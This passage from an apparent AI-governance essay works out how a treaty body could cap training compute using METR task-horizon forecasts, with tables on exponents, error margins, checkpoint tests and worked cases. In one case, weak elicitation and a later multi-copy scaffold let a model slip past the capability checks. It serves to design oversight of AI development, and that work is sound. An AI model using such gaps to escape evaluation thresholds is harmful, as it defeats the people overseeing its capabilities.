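Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, so the body should check how its decision changes with other exponents. The first table shows the permitted effective compute as a multiple of the predecessor's.

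| Error margin and ceiling | Exponent 0.454 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 (86 hours) | 12.7 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| 3.1 (53 hours) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 5.0 (33 hours) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

With a higher exponent, the company reaches the ceiling with less effective compute. A higher exponent also lowers the estimate of how fast methods are improving, because a smaller increase in effective compute is then enough to explain the tenfold yearly growth in horizons. If compute per run still grows fourfold a year, methods would be improving about 41-fold a year with an exponent of 0.454, 25-fold with 0.5, and 7-fold with 0.7. The second table uses these rates to calculate the limit on training compute for a run six months later.

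| Error margin and ceiling | Exponent 0.454 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 (86 hours) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.1 (53 hours) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 (33 hours) | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The limit now rises with the exponent or stays the same. In the top row, the ceiling of 86 hours happens to equal the horizon a 27-hour model would reach after six months on the 2026 trend. The company may therefore double its compute whatever the exponent is, as it would have done without a treaty.

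The margin affects the limit much more than the exponent does. Going from the top row to the bottom row cuts the limit by a factor of four to eight, while changing the exponent alters it by a factor of two at most. A treaty body with a small research budget should probably spend more of it on measuring how far forecasts miss than on estimating the exponent precisely.

The two effects of the exponent offset each other only if the exponent stays the same above 27 hours. If difficulty levels off for longer tasks, past growth does not reflect the higher exponent that applies to them, and every figure in the second table is too high.

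### Tests during pretraining

The company plans to use a tenth of its licensed compute for post-training and the rest for pretraining. Inspectors test a finished copy of the model after an eighth, a quarter and half of pretraining, and again at the end. They adjust each result to estimate the horizon after full post-training, using the previous model as a guide. If the forecast is right, the adjusted horizons will be about 19, 27, 38 and 53 hours.

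The body orders the company to stop if a corrected horizon exceeds

167 / (1.4 × 1.5) ≈ 79 hours

The 1.4 is the growth expected before the next test, when effective compute will have doubled. The 1.5 is an assumed allowance for weak elicitation; the true shortfall depends on how much work goes into each test. According to METR, the roughly 1,000 attempts in a full evaluation could in theory finish in about a day. Much of the rest of the evaluation time goes into elicitation, restarting failed runs, and checking that the model had enough tokens to finish. If inspectors skip that last check, a model that ran out of tokens will seem less capable than it is.

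The 79-hour line is higher than the 53-hour ceiling because a test leaves less uncertainty than a forecast. Even so, the line catches only large surprises. If the corrected horizon were 60 hours at the halfway point, well above the expected 38, the run could continue even though the finished model would be on course for 85 hours. With the full elicitation shortfall, the model would still finish at about 127 hours.

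This is less cautious than the standard for applications. If corrected horizons are typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a model at the line has about a 16% chance of exceeding 167 hours by the next test. To keep that chance at 5%, a body would use the stricter line of 61 hours worked out earlier for checkpoints.

### A separate budget for post-training

The post-training budget is 3.9 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the total. The company can't move unused pretraining compute into it, because the same compute might lengthen the horizon more in post-training than in pretraining. Inspectors test the model when the company has used a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and half of the budget, and at the end. They also test it after any change of recipe.

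These checkpoints need no correction for missing post-training, so the 79-hour line still applies. The line would rise to 89 hours if the body used the growth factor of 1.25 per doubling estimated from o1 and o3 instead of 1.4. But horizons can grow faster early in this stage, so the body keeps the 79-hour line.

A company might instead ask for four times the post-training budget. The two extra doublings could lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.25², or about 1.6, and raise the forecast from 53 to 83 hours. To bring the forecast back to 53 hours, the company would have to cut its pretraining compute by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, from 3.5 × 10^25 operations to 1.4 × 10^25. This calculation assumes that the gains from pretraining and post-training multiply, which may not hold for a recipe that depends on a strong base model.

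### The final measurement and the next applicant

The finished model has a measured horizon of 60 hours. This estimate is below the rule's trigger, so the company may release the model. The body then uses the result to revise its assumptions.

If effective compute rose 3.9-fold, growth from 27 to 60 hours implies an exponent of 0.59. But the exponent could still be 0.5, in which case methods improved about 40-fold a year instead of 25-fold. One measurement can't show which explanation is right, though the company's loss curves help with the part that comes from pretraining.

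In any case, one result shouldn't change the body's exponent much. Suppose its exponent of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.1, and comparisons between two models' horizons are typically off by a factor of 1.5. The standard formula for combining uncertain estimates gives the new estimate about a tenth of the weight, and the exponent rises to 0.51.

The comparison is fair only if inspectors measure both models in the same way. When METR moved to its larger task suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some needed major scaffold changes. A treaty should therefore require companies to keep the previous model in working order. Inspectors should also fit both models' success curves with the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models predicted held-out results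 better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. This error in the human times might not cancel in this comparison, and the growth from 27 to 60 hours would then be an underestimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

The margin depends on the record of all companies' forecasts. If the first five have a typical error of a factor of 1.5, the body can't yet be sure that the sixth will be as accurate, so it uses the t-distribution, which allows for small samples. This gives a margin of 2.3 and a ceiling of 74 hours. After twenty forecasts with the same typical error, the margin is 2.0 and the ceiling is 83 hours. Both margins assume that the errors are independent and that forecasts aren't consistently too low.

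This company can make further progress only if the margin shrinks. Its new model, at 60 hours, is already above the 53-hour ceiling. If the margin stays at 3.1, the next run could use only 0.8 times the new model's effective compute and would produce a weaker model. If a smaller margin raised the ceiling to 83 hours, the next run could use 1.9 times as much.

### A harmless run that the rule stops

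Suppose the same company had applied to use 10^26 operations, twice its predecessor's training compute. The body assumes that methods improve 25-fold a year, so it expects ten times the effective compute and a horizon of 27 × √10, or about 85 hours. Because this is above 53 hours, the body bars the run.

The company's methods have actually improved only 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute would have risen 3.7-fold, and the model's horizon would have been 52 hours, less than a third of the trigger. The exponent and the margin were right, and the error came entirely from the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

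The forecasters who thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 made a similar mistake. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted that several recent training runs were much larger than GPT-4's but none had produced a very large jump. A body with an eight-hour trigger could have barred GPT-5 based on such forecasts, although eight hours turned out to be 3.5 times GPT-5's horizon.

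If the body wrongly bars a run, the mistake is hard to learn from because there is no model to measure. The body would do better to license the cautious 3.9 × 10^25 operations first and monitor the loss. If methods had improved fivefold, the new run would reach each loss value with a fifth of the operations its predecessor needed. Inspectors would instead find that it needs more than half as many. They could then extend the licence towards 10^26, provided the company had trained at a constant learning rate and could continue the same run.

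Before extending the licence, the body should also have the company apply its newest post-training recipe to the old base model, in case the missing progress is in post-training.

### A crossing that the rule lets through

In the opposite error, the body assumes that methods improve at the historical rate of 3.5-fold a year, when they have actually improved 25-fold a year. It licenses 2.1 times the predecessor's compute and forecasts a task horizon of 53 hours. But effective compute rises about 10.5-fold, and the model is heading for a horizon of 87 hours.

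Halfway through pretraining, the model's true horizon with full post-training is 62 hours. A quick test that underestimates the horizon by a factor of 1.5 gives 41 hours. At the end of pretraining, the true horizon is 87 hours and the test gives 58. Both test results are higher than the forecast implies, but neither reaches 79 hours, so the tests don't stop the run. The final evaluation measures the full 87 hours, and the body clears the model.

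A few weeks later, the company's engineers build a scaffold that divides a project among many copies of the model, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3, to 200 hours. The clearance lapses when the scaffold changes, so inspectors test again and find that the horizon has crossed the threshold. By then the model already exists, and staff may have been using it.

Correcting one assumption at a time shows what went wrong.

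| Improvement in methods | Gain from the best later scaffold | Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5-fold a year, as assumed | 1.5, as allowed for in tests | 80 hours |
| 25-fold a year | 1.5 | 131 hours |
| 3.5-fold a year | 2.3 | 123 hours |
| 25-fold a year | 2.3 | 200 hours |

Neither error alone would have taken the model past the 167-hour trigger. The wrong rate of progress used up about half of the error margin, and the elicitation allowance was too small to cover what remained. A stricter final measurement would also have helped. If the treaty had required the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the trigger, and the interval had extended to twice the estimate, the 87-hour model would have narrowly failed at 174 hours.

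The gain of 2.3 from a scaffold is an assumption. In March, Cotra saw a much larger gap between measured horizons and agents' best projects, but part of that gap comes from the kind of task, so it doesn't show how much a scaffold would add on METR's suite.

The body has more control over its estimate of algorithmic progress, but that estimate is uncertain even with good access. METR, for example, estimates a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Suppose effective compute used to grow 14-fold a year, 3.5-fold from methods and fourfold from compute, and capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. An acceleration of 1.3 then implies that methods now improve about 8-fold a year, and an acceleration of 2 implies 49-fold. The company's compute limit would be 1.4 times its predecessor's in the first case and 0.6 times in the second. An acceleration of 3 would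 imply nearly 700-fold, which is hard to believe, so the exponent may have risen too.

With a range this wide, the body should start by assuming the faster rate. If that assumption is wrong, the body can extend the licence a few weeks into the run, and the company loses some time. If the body instead wrongly assumed the slower rate, it might not find out until the model was finished.
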